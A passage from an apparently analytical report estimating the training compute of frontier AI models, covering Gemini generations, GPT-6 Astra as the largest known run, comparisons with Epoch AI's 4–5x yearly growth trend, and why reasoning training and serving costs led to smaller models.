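| 180 days | 9.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |

Epoch AI's hardware calculation for Gemini Ultra assumed 40–60% utilisation and gave about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The explanatory text gave a run length of three to six months, but the code used one to six. Using the range in the text would have raised the result to about 10^26. Epoch AI then combined the hardware figure with estimates from benchmark scores to reach 5.0 × 10^25. It describes its hardware inputs as "guesstimates" and labels the entry speculative in its database. SemiAnalysis placed Ultra at about 7 × 10^25 in a 2024 chart.

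Google reports a "goodput" of 97% for its largest training job, up from 85% on earlier models. Goodput is the share of elapsed time spent computing useful new steps, regardless of how fast the chips run. A run can have 97% goodput and 40% utilisation, so the figure rules out long stoppages but shows little else about the run.

Google also says that it chose the number of training tokens for its largest models by the method of Hoffmann and colleagues, whose 2022 study found the best split of compute between model size and data. The usual rule of thumb from that study is 20 tokens per parameter. For a dense model, the standard formula then needs only one unknown:

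C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

Training compute of 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP would mean about 645 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens. A reliable leak of either number would therefore reveal the compute, but no such leak has settled the question.

Estimating compute from cost is even less reliable. Cottier and colleagues had to estimate a price for the TPUv4. They took the geometric mean, roughly $5,200, of its estimated manufacturing cost (about $2,200) and the estimated price of a GPU with equivalent performance (about $12,100). For Ultra, they estimate that the final run's hardware and energy cost about $30 million and that its power capacity was around 35 megawatts. Both figures depend on assumptions about the chips, so neither can confirm the compute estimate.

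### Why Gemini 1.5 Pro came out lower

Gemini 1.5 Pro followed Ultra by ten weeks, and Epoch AI's figure for its training compute is less than a third of Ultra's. The main reason is probably that it succeeded the mid-sized Pro model rather than Ultra. Google's first generation came in three sizes, Ultra, Pro and Nano, and the first Pro model took "a fraction of the Ultra's resources" to pretrain, according to *Gemini*. Version 1.5 Pro also used a mixture-of-experts design, which reduces the arithmetic per token.

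The size of the drop is uncertain because Epoch AI made the two estimates differently, and for 1.5 Pro it had only benchmark scores. Estimates made that way are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the 1.5 Pro estimate is too high by that much, the true figure is 7 × 10^24 FLOP, below the list's 10^25 threshold. If it is too low by a factor of 5, the edge of the 90% interval, the true figure is 8 × 10^25, above Ultra.

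The estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, because the method overestimates the training compute of efficient models and Google had changed the architecture to get more from each operation.

### Gemini 2.0 and 2.5

Epoch AI did not give a numerical estimate of training compute for the next two Pro models. Gemini 2.0 Pro came out too late for the benchmark curves to apply, and the curves do not fit reasoning models such as 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI argued instead that both models were at least as capable as 1.5 Pro, or built on a base model that was, and that Google DeepMind had the hardware for training runs above 10^25 FLOP.

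The first half of that argument is weak. Gemini 1.5 Pro may have used less than 10^25 FLOP, and a later model can match an earlier one with far less compute, as Llama 4 Maverick did. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) is better evidence. It describes training one model synchronously on "multiple 8960-chip pods" of TPUv5p chips across multiple data centres. A TPUv5p has a 16-bit peak of 4.59 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so one pod at 40% utilisation performs about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in three months.

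| Pods | Chips | Three-month run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17,920 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 35,840 | 5.1 × 10^25 |
| 8 | 71,680 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 16 | 143,360 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| 36 | 322,560 | 4.6 × 10^26 |

"Multiple" means at least two pods, which would pass 10^25 FLOP in about five weeks, so the threshold claim is probably right, at least for the largest model in the family. The last row shows what Google would have needed to match Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3.

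The failures described in the report are a clue to where the run belongs in the table. Hardware problems interrupted it several times an hour. Patel and Nishball calculated a similar rate for 100,000 H100s, with a first failure after 26 minutes. If TPU systems failed as often per chip, the run would have used roughly 100,000 chips, or 11 pods, and about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP over three months. This is weak evidence at best, because TPU pods have a different network and Google may count interruptions differently.

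Google had also changed how the system recovered from failures. Instead of waiting ten minutes or more for replacement machines, it dropped the failed group of chips, lost tens of seconds, and continued at about 97% of normal throughput. The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing, but about 4.5% of the steps they computed were repeats, so roughly 89% of the time went to new steps. Ignoring these losses would put a compute estimate off by about a tenth, a much smaller error than the one from not knowing the number of pods.

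The only thing Google says about post-training compute is that it increased the amount used for reinforcement learning. It doesn't give the ratio to pretraining compute, so even a correct pod count would not be enough to calculate total training compute.

Earlier guesses based on the hardware Google owned were much higher. When Gemini 2.0 appeared, Google was making clusters of 100,000 TPUv6e chips available to customers, and one outside calculation assumed that Google had trained the model on two or three of these clusters. That would give 6–9 × 10^26 FLOP, more than any estimate for Grok 4. The later report names the older TPUv5p as the hardware for the 2.X family. It does not list 2.0 Pro among the models it introduces, so the guess could conceivably still hold for that model, but the discrepancy suggests that estimating compute from the hardware a company owns is unreliable.

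### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

According to SemiAnalysis, Google trained Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs. Others have mostly inferred its scale from how good the model was. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz took it as proof that the scaling laws still held, and the investment firm Bridgewater expected other developers to follow Google in scaling up pretraining. Bridgewater also thought Gemini 3 had probably gone through less post-training than GPT-5 Pro. A strong model could come from a very large run, but also from better data or a better training recipe.

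Bridgewater cites DeepSeek, which attributed the gap between its V3.2 model and Gemini 3 to its own smaller pretraining compute when it released V3.2. DeepSeek presumably doesn't know Google's total. Its own V3 base model had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and practically any frontier run would be larger than that.

Attempts to infer the model's size have also had little success. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, saw no reliable evidence for the popular belief that Gemini 3 Pro is small, since a fast model may be a sparse mixture of experts. The thread also mentions an estimate of 7.5 trillion parameters that assumed 4-bit numbers. If that estimate was calculated from the amount of memory, assuming 8-bit numbers instead would halve it.

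Gemini 4's dates are clearer than its scale. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over management of Google DeepMind in August 2026, said in late September that the model was nearing release, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*. He also said it was in early post-training, according to *轮到谷歌踩油门了！Gemini 4泄漏、TPU上天、工程师因「太快」辞职* (田, 2026). He announced the first version on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), and general access followed on 13 October.

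If "early" was accurate, post-training was short. Twenty days of reinforcement learning on 100,000 H100 equivalents at 10% utilisation comes to only 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, though Google could have used far more chips. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats model training as part of its safety mitigations, and its chapters on mitigations and misuse have no headings for compute or hardware.

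田 reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro was due in June 2026, but that Google paused work on it to concentrate on the smaller Flash models. It is unknown whether Google had already pretrained a large base model for it.

### Could a Gemini run be the true record?

Google certainly had enough chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.58 million H100 equivalents for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, that many chips would perform 4.9 × 10^27 FLOP in three months. About a tenth of them (6% to 16% across the interval) would match Epoch AI's compute figure for Grok 4 in the same time.

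That is a very loose upper bound on a Gemini run. The 1.58 million covers research and serving users as well as training, and the interval is wide because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other AI products. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2026 that Gemini and Google Cloud had fought over compute and that Cloud had won. Because Google puts its models into Search, it also has a strong reason to keep them cheap to run, which favours smaller models.

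The bound rules out some extrapolations. Demis Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu's predecessor, reportedly called a tenfold increase in compute per generation a good number to aim for. Starting from Gemini 1.0 Ultra, that would give 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Gemini 2 and 5 × 10^27 for Gemini 3. The second figure would require the entire end-of-2025 stock for three months, but Google released Gemini 3 in November, before the year ended. Extending the 4.9x yearly growth that Epoch AI measured for Google's largest models up to 2024 gives a more feasible 1.1 × 10^27 for Gemini 3. But that estimate can't be used to test the growth trend, because it assumes the trend continued.

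In 2023, SemiAnalysis expected Google to reach five times GPT-4's pretraining compute by the end of that year and thought it could reach twenty times by the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini Ultra used 2.4 times GPT-4's total training compute, though the hardware calculation that gives 10^26 FLOP would make the first forecast almost exactly right. Twenty times GPT-4 is 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP, close to Grok 3. If Google finished a run of that size on schedule, it held the record before xAI did, but nobody outside Google can tell whether such a run took place.

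The case for a very large training run is weakest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which would have needed about 36 pods for three months to match Grok 3. It is stronger for Gemini 3. For Gemini 4, two months of pretraining on about 15% of DeepMind's end-of-2025 chips would be enough to match Grok 4, and Google has shown that it can train one model across several sites. A Gemini 4 run above 5 × 10^26 FLOP is therefore quite plausible, but the evidence only shows that Google could carry one out.

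The record for training compute could also belong to a model Google never released. Google's Flash and smaller models learn from a larger teacher model, which *Gemini 2.5* does not identify. The teacher may just be the Pro model. If it was something bigger, the public would see only the student models, and their training compute would give no sign of the larger one.

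## The observed runs compared with the trend

The largest training runs stayed close to the 4–5x yearly trend until mid-2025 and have since fallen behind it. Grok 3 and Grok 4 were about as large as the trend predicted. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the largest run with a public compute figure, used 2.6 to 5.6 times less compute than the trend predicted for its release date in September 2026.

The comparison uses the two growth rates that Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommended in May 2024 as a baseline for the future. It starts from GPT-4, released on 15 March 2023:

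expected compute = 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP × g^t

Here g is 4 or 5 and t is the number of years since GPT-4. Grok 3 came out 1.93 years after GPT-4, which was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Multiplying that by 4^1.93 (14.5) and by 5^1.93 (22.3) gives a trend value for Grok 3 of between 3.0 × 10^26 and 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The table shows the same calculation for the other models, with compute in units of 10^25 FLOP.

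| Model | Released | Years after GPT-4 | Estimate | Basis of estimate | Expected at 4x | Expected at 5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 0.73 | 5.0 | hardware and benchmark scores | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 0.92 | 1.6 | benchmark scores | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 0.97 | 1.6 | benchmark scores | 8.1 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.16 | 3.8 | benchmark scores | 10 | 14 |
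| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.27 | 2.7 | benchmark scores | 12 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 1.36 | 3.8 | published inputs | 14 | 19 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 1.93 | 35 | cluster and xAI's statements | 30 | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.95 | 3.3 | remarks about cost | 31 | 48 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1.96 | 21 | not stated | 32 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 2.06 | 0.22 | published inputs | 37 | 58 |
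| Llama 4 Behemoth | previewed April 2025 | 2.06 | 5.2 | published inputs | 37 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.19 | 15 | comparison with other models | 44 | 71 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 2.32 | 50 | scaled up from Grok 3 | 52 | 88 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.40 | about 5 | assumed base model plus RL | 59 | 100 |
| Most 2026 Claude models | from January 2026 | 2.80 | under 10 | Anthropic's stated limit | 100 | 190 |
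| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 3.47 | about 100 | press figure | 260 | 560 |
| Trend on 5 December 2026 | – | 3.73 | – | – | 370 | 850 |

Epoch AI has revised four of the figures since its mid-2025 list. It lowered Grok 3 from 4.6 × 10^26 to 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, raised GPT-4.5 from 6.4 × 10^25 to 2.1 × 10^26, and slightly reduced Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4.5's new figure is exactly ten times GPT-4's, the increase its name implied, and fits the reported training costs much better than the old one. The change to Grok 3 widens the gap between it and Grok 4 from less than 0.5 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for a substantial reinforcement learning stage.

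Grok 3 is the only model in the table within the expected range, although Grok 4 misses it by 4% and Gemini Ultra by 14%. GPT-4.5 was about a third below it. The expected compute was 12 to 20 times what GPT-5 used, 9 to 15 times what Claude 3.7 Sonnet used, and at least ten times what most of Anthropic's 2026 models used. The trend describes the largest runs, and most models are always smaller, so these gaps would cast doubt on it only if no model reached the expected range.

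### GPT-6 Astra as the new record

Epoch AI's summary of its findings still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, but the summary is out of date. It lists about 3,200 entries in the model database, while Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists more than 3,700 as of 24 November 2026.

OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its largest training run yet, using more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This confirms Epoch AI's prediction, which was only probable based on the loss curve, that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5.

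The total comes from a *New York Times* feature of 15 October 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays it as "nearly an octillion" calculations (just under 10^27) and fifty million times the 18 quintillion used for GPT-1, which gives 9 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's database has the same figure for GPT-1, so the newspaper may well have taken the whole series from that database.

The total is plausible given the hardware. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said OpenAI trained Astra on Grace Blackwell-generation chips. Each chip has a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would perform 10^20 FLOP/s and take 116 days to reach 10^27 FLOP. In 8-bit arithmetic at 35% utilisation, they would take 66 days. Both are normal lengths for a frontier run.

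If Grok 4 were still the largest run, the trend value for December 2026 would be 7 to 17 times the largest run's compute. With Astra now the largest, it is 4 to 9 times.

The gap looks smaller when measured in time. The trend reaches 10^27 FLOP in August 2025 at 5x a year and in late December 2025 at 4x, so Astra arrived 8 to 13 months behind the trend. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue OpenAI's earlier pattern, a scale OpenAI reached one generation later.

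Record training compute grew 4.3x a year from GPT-4 to Grok 3, within the 4–5x trend. It grew 2.0x a year from Grok 3 to Astra.

### Changing the starting point and the Grok figures

OpenAI published GPT-3's total training compute, so starting from GPT-3 avoids relying on the uncertain estimate for GPT-4. But the extrapolation then covers almost three more years, which makes the range between the 4x and 5x projections much wider. The units are again 10^25 FLOP.

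| Model or date | Estimate | Expected from GPT-4 | Expected from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 35 | 30–47 | 22–63 |
| Grok 4 | 50 | 52–88 | 37–120 |
| GPT-5 | about 5 | 59–100 | 41–130 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 100 | 260–560 | 180–750 |
| 5 December 2026 | – | 370–850 | 260–1,100 |

Grok 4 moves from just below the range to well inside it. GPT-5 is still at least eight times too small. Astra also still falls short, but at 4x a year the gap is less than a factor of two, and a figure relayed from a newspaper could well be off by that much. The case that the trend has held is therefore strongest when the projection starts from GPT-3 and assumes growth of 4x a year, but even then the record in December 2026 is too low by a factor of 2.6.

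The published estimates for Grok 3 are all within the range calculated from GPT-4: Epoch AI's old figure of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, its new one of 3.5 × 10^26, and Vladimir Nesov's 3.1 × 10^26 for pretraining alone. Grok 4 was already just below the 4x line, and Nesov's lowest total of 3.7 × 10^26 puts it slightly further below, at 29%. A run of that size would have been on the line three months earlier.

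Nesov's lower figure also makes the later slowdown look milder. It implies that the record grew 2.4x a year from Grok 4 to Astra, compared with 1.8x using Epoch AI's estimate, though both rates are far below 4x.

An error in GPT-4's estimated training compute would shift every expected value by the same factor. Astra would fall on the 4x line only if GPT-4 had used about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate is 2.6 times that. The reported chips and training time give at least 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP at normal utilisation, so a total of 8 × 10^24 would mean the reports were badly wrong.

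### The record, the top ten and the most capable model

"The frontier" can mean the single largest run, the group of largest runs, or the most capable model. Epoch AI fitted the trend to groups of the five or ten largest runs. The single largest run is easier to follow, but it depends on one company's decisions.

Ranking the models in Epoch AI's public table on the same day in three successive years shows how far the record and the group can diverge:

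| On 5 September | Largest run (FLOP) | Fifth largest | Tenth largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 2024 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| Growth, 2023–24 | 2.4x | 12x | 18x |
| Growth, 2024–25 | 10x | 1.7x | 1.7x |

In the first year, the record barely moved, while the fifth- and tenth-largest runs grew quickly as other developers caught up with GPT-4. In the second, xAI raised the record tenfold, and the fifth- and tenth-largest runs grew by only two-thirds. Over the two years, the largest, fifth-largest and tenth-largest runs each grew between 4.4x and 5.5x a year, though their growth in either single year was well above or well below that range.

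The table omits models without a compute estimate, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Adding the available estimates for those two and for Claude Sonnet 4 raises the tenth-largest run in 2025 to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so it grew 2.1x instead of 1.7x, still less than half the trend. Growth therefore slowed for the large runs as a group before it slowed for the record run, at least among models with estimates.

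The compute behind the most capable models has grown more slowly than either. Epoch AI noted that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, which is growth of under 1.6x a year. Its explanation was that the models trained with the most compute are not always the best, and it cited Behemoth as a model that used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its rivals. But Epoch AI's own estimates are that Behemoth used only 2.5 times GPT-4's compute, so Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, which used much more, would be better examples.

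The leading models of 2026 used widely different amounts of compute. Kaplan's limit of 10^26 FLOP applies to some Claude models that advanced the frontier, so they used less than five times GPT-4's compute. Astra used nearly 50 times GPT-4's compute. The growth rate on a chart of the best models could therefore vary widely, depending on which company was ahead that month.

### Fewer large models than expected

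Another test of the trend is the number of models above a fixed compute threshold, which depends less on any single record. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected how many notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP, assuming the largest run's compute kept growing 4.6x a year. The median projection was about 30 models by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one.

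The projection counts each new training run once, so a post-trained version of an existing base model does not add to the total. By that rule, GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and GPT-6 Astra count, and Grok 4 counts only if xAI pretrained a new base model for it. Claude Opus 4 has been estimated at above 10^26 FLOP but probably used less. Three or four models therefore have a credible estimate above the threshold.

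Many others probably passed it without anyone publishing a number. Mythos, Fable, Opus 5.5, Gemini 3, Gemini 4 and GPT-5.5 are all reasonable candidates. Counting them all gives about ten, which matches the conservative scenario.

That scenario assumed that developers would finish the clusters already under construction and then stop increasing their investment, perhaps because AI progress had disappointed them. Investment has instead kept rising. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, so a shortage of investment cannot explain the low count.

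### A slowdown, a pause or runs nobody can see

Secrecy could account for part of the shortfall. In 2023, according to Epoch AI, only 44 of 70 notable base models had a compute estimate. Epoch AI expects the largest models of any period to be publicly known, but their compute may not be. Astra came out six weeks before a figure for its compute appeared in the press. Poleg, who tracks the record in *Frontier training compute* using Epoch AI's data, warns that the figures for recent months can change as Epoch AI adds models.

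A hidden run would have to reach 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP to put the record back on the 4x-per-year trend line in December 2026. It would occupy 1.2 million H100 equivalents for three months at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic, about 690,000 would be enough. xAI's Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, has 1.5 million H100 equivalents.

Google is the most likely company to have done this unnoticed, because it can spread one run over several sites and publishes almost nothing about its compute. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But Google could hardly have installed chips that arrived between July and September, used them for a three-month run and then used them for post-training before early December. Most of the training would have had to run on chips Google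 had before July, which were also needed to serve its products.

Anthropic's disclosure is another reason to doubt that hidden runs close the gap, since the company gave a limit below what outsiders had estimated. Hidden runs probably make the true shortfall somewhat smaller than fourfold to ninefold, but only an extraordinarily large one would eliminate it.

A pause between hardware generations explains more of the difference from the trend. One participant in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* describes training systems as advancing 12x every two years from 2022, in three steps, and counts the gigawatt-scale systems of 2026 as the second. The record for training compute would then jump when a new generation of clusters comes into use and change little in between. Training compute rose 17x from GPT-4 to Grok 3 in just under two years, which fits this pattern well.

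Another twelvefold step from Grok 3 would give 4.2 × 10^27 FLOP in early 2027. OpenAI's plans imply about the same figure. Huang mentioned 400,000 GPUs for Astra's successor, four times as many as Astra used, and these would perform about 4 × 10^27 FLOP if they ran for the same time. On this reading, Astra used the new generation early and only in part, and the shortfall in December 2026 is partly due to the timing of the measurement.

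A pause explains the flat stretch since Grok 4, but a 12x step every two years is only 3.5x a year, which is below the 4–5x trend. Even if the next run arrived on schedule in February 2027, it would be slightly below the 4x line, which by then will have reached 4.9 × 10^27 FLOP. If it came out in July, it would be about half the size expected from that line.

Longer runs accounted for about a third of the old trend's growth, and Epoch AI warns that compute could grow more slowly after 2027, once runs stop getting longer. The record runs may have stopped getting longer already, since the estimates for GPT-4, Grok 3's pretraining and Astra are all between two and four months. If run length had been growing 1.4x a year and then stopped, compute growth would fall from 4–5x to 2.9–3.6x a year, even if developers kept adding computing power at the same rate.

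The peak speed of the hardware behind these runs is roughly consistent with that. GPT-4's cluster reportedly had 20,000 to 25,000 A100s, with a combined peak of 6.2–7.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s, while Astra's 100,000 Blackwell chips have a combined peak of 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s. That is a 32- to 40-fold increase, or 2.7–2.9x a year. Developers could have gone faster, since Epoch AI finds that the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year.

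The evidence therefore suggests that growth in the record run has really slowed, though a pause between generations makes the slowdown look sharper than it is, and runs without published figures may mean it is milder still. Underlying growth of about 3x a year is consistent with Astra's training compute relative to GPT-4's and with the growth of large clusters. This is a rough judgement based on very few record runs, and one large release could change it.

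Epoch AI's latest growth rates, 5x a year for frontier language models and 4.7x for all notable models, do not show a slowdown, but neither is a good measure of the past year. The data behind the 4.7x rate end in September 2025, when Grok 4 was close to the trend line. The 5x rate is an average since 2020, so a year or two of slower growth barely changes it. The average growth in record training compute since GPT-3 has already fallen, from 4.4x a year as of Grok 3 to 3.6x as of Astra.

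Even if growth returned to 4x a year from Astra onward, the largest runs would remain a factor of 2.6 below the 4x trend line. Reaching that line by the end of 2027 would take a run of 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP, 16 times Astra's size, within 16 months. Developers have announced nothing close to that. Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next large model is 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, and even the most generous assumptions about xAI's 10-trillion-parameter model give 5.1 × 10^27.

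## Why some flagship models used less training compute

GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 mainly because reinforcement learning, which still took little compute in early 2025, gave OpenAI more improvement per FLOP than further pretraining did. Developers had also been shrinking their models since 2023 to make them cheaper to serve. Llama 4 Maverick's training compute was low because it used a mixture-of-experts design and was trained with a much larger teacher model. In 2026 OpenAI went back to larger runs, while most of Anthropic's models stayed below 10^26 FLOP.

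### How much pretraining the new methods replaced

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI argues that the reasoning methods that appeared around September 2024 upset this balance, because tripling post-training compute now helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute and cost far less. It estimates that a model with reasoning training needs only about a tenth of the pretraining to perform equally well, and illustrates the saving with round sums:

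| | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older post-training | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Reasoning training | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

The tenfold figure is based on Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which fits a curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models. Epoch AI uses a similar method to estimate undisclosed compute. The analysis assumes that o1 is GPT-4o with reasoning training added, and uses the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its actual pretraining compute. Other benchmarks and pairs of models gave ratios between 1 and 100.

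Only part of the gain comes from training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended reasoning, and comparing both modes with Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests that the training and the longer reasoning contribute about equally. Since the two effects multiply, a tenfold gain would be roughly threefold from each. Extended reasoning made 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, so a developer uses some of the compute it saves in training to run the model.

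The gain also varies by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning models were hardly better at guessing where a photograph was taken. The method works best on mathematics and programming, where a grader can easily check the answer.

OpenAI's loss curve stayed almost flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which supports the basic argument. Mowshowitz concludes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

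The reduction in compute for GPT-5 was probably smaller than in the illustration. GPT-5 used about a quarter of GPT-4.5's compute, according to the latest estimates. OpenAI was trying to outperform GPT-4.5 and probably used some of the compute it saved on a larger RL stage.

Reasoning training made a smaller base model good enough, but developers could still use a larger one. xAI apparently used the same amount of pretraining compute for Grok 4 as for Grok 3 and added a great deal of RL. Reasoning training also cannot explain the size of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released months before its first reasoning model, or of Maverick, which was not a reasoning model.

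### Why OpenAI did not post-train a larger model

However well RL worked, Epoch AI thinks it wasn't practical by August 2025 for OpenAI to apply it to GPT-4.5, or to continue RL on a smaller model until its total training compute matched GPT-4.5's.

A larger model takes more time and compute for every attempt at a task. If OpenAI had increased model size and training text in proportion, six times the pretraining compute would mean about 2.4 times the active parameters, and every RL token would take 2.4 times the arithmetic. The experiments developers run to find out which tasks, graders and settings work would also be slower and use more compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

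A longer RL stage on the smaller model would have run short of suitable problems. RL needs hard problems whose answers can be scored reliably, and these take time to design and collect. Once a model can solve most of the available problems, it gains little from further attempts at them.

OpenAI was also short of time. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at programming, and Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which he called "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective. Another pretraining run would have taken several months, with RL to follow, and would have delayed OpenAI's response to Anthropic.

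These explanations are outsiders' inferences about OpenAI's motives, and Grok 4 is a partial counterexample. xAI put a model with 3 trillion parameters through large-scale RL by July 2025, so a company willing to commit its cluster to the larger project could do it. But Grok 4 was not clearly better than GPT-5. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the publication Transformer that xAI was trying to "brute force" a result, and some observers suspect that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements its rivals had. If they are right, OpenAI lost little by choosing the smaller run.

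### The cost of serving a model

A developer uses compute to train a model and then again every time a customer uses it. Each token takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter in training and 2 in serving. For a model with N active parameters, D training tokens and T tokens served over its lifetime, the total is:

lifetime compute = 6ND + 2NT

Serving a model takes more compute than training it once the model has served more than three times as many tokens as it was trained on, counting both the text customers send and the text the model writes. A smaller model reduces both training and serving compute, whereas a longer training run adds only to training compute.

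Training a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the same as training one with 250 billion active parameters on 80 trillion tokens. The smaller model needs a quarter as much compute for each token served.

| Tokens served | 1 trillion parameters: lifetime FLOP | 250 billion parameters: lifetime FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
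| 100 trillion | 3.2 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 1,000 trillion | 2.1 × 10^27 | 6.2 × 10^26 |

Model size makes little difference to lifetime compute at 10 trillion tokens, but at 1,000 trillion the larger model uses more than three times as much as the smaller one. Reasoning widens this gap, because generating ten times as many tokens per answer moves a model down one row of the table.

The smaller model may be slightly less capable. The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts loss from model size and data:

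L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The formula's published constants give both models a loss of about 1.80. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to 47 small models, some trained on far more text per parameter than usual. The new constants give 1.77 for the larger model and 1.81 for the smaller. Neither fit is reliable for models this large, since the biggest of the 47 had 6 billion parameters. But the paper also found that the original constants overstate the benefit of very long training, so the smaller model is probably slightly worse.

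A developer who wants to avoid that drop in quality has to train the smaller model for even longer. Sardana and colleagues calculated how to reach a given loss with the least total compute for training and serving, when the developer knows how many tokens it will serve. To match a conventionally trained model with 30 billion parameters while serving 10 trillion tokens, the optimal model has 13.6 billion parameters and trains on 2.84 times as much text. Lifetime compute falls by 28%, but training compute rises by 29%, since 13.6/30 × 2.84 is 1.29. Saving compute on serving therefore explains why models became smaller, but by itself it increases training compute.

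This was already happening before reasoning models. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, argues that demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4 far exceeded what developers had planned for. They had been choosing model sizes to minimise training compute, and serving suddenly became a large part of their costs. The prices in the table show this change. Erdil compiled the figures for the first four models in December 2024, and the last two prices are OpenAI's launch prices.

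| Model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $60 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | up to 55 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | $10 | 100–150 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | about 60 |
| GPT-4.5 | $150 | – |
| GPT-5 | $10 | – |

Erdil modelled how fast and how cheaply H200 chips could serve GPT-4, which reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters, and scaled-down versions of it. GPT-4o's speed and price were consistent with a model about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion total parameters, give or take a factor of two. The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was roughly 400 billion.

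The compute estimates provide a check on those sizes. If GPT-4o has 200 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token, Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP implies about 32 trillion training tokens, which is plausible. If it uses only a quarter of them for each token, the estimate implies 127 trillion, which is hard to believe for a model from May 2024. In that case, the compute estimate is probably too high or the size estimate too low.

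The price table shows that GPT-4.5's output cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o's, and that GPT-5 returned to GPT-4o's price. This fits the view that OpenAI built GPT-5 on a much smaller base model than GPT-4.5. The price gap could overstate the difference in size if OpenAI priced GPT-4.5 high to discourage heavy use of scarce chips. But even if the true cost gap was only half the price gap, RL on GPT-4.5 would have cost several times as much per token as on GPT-4o.

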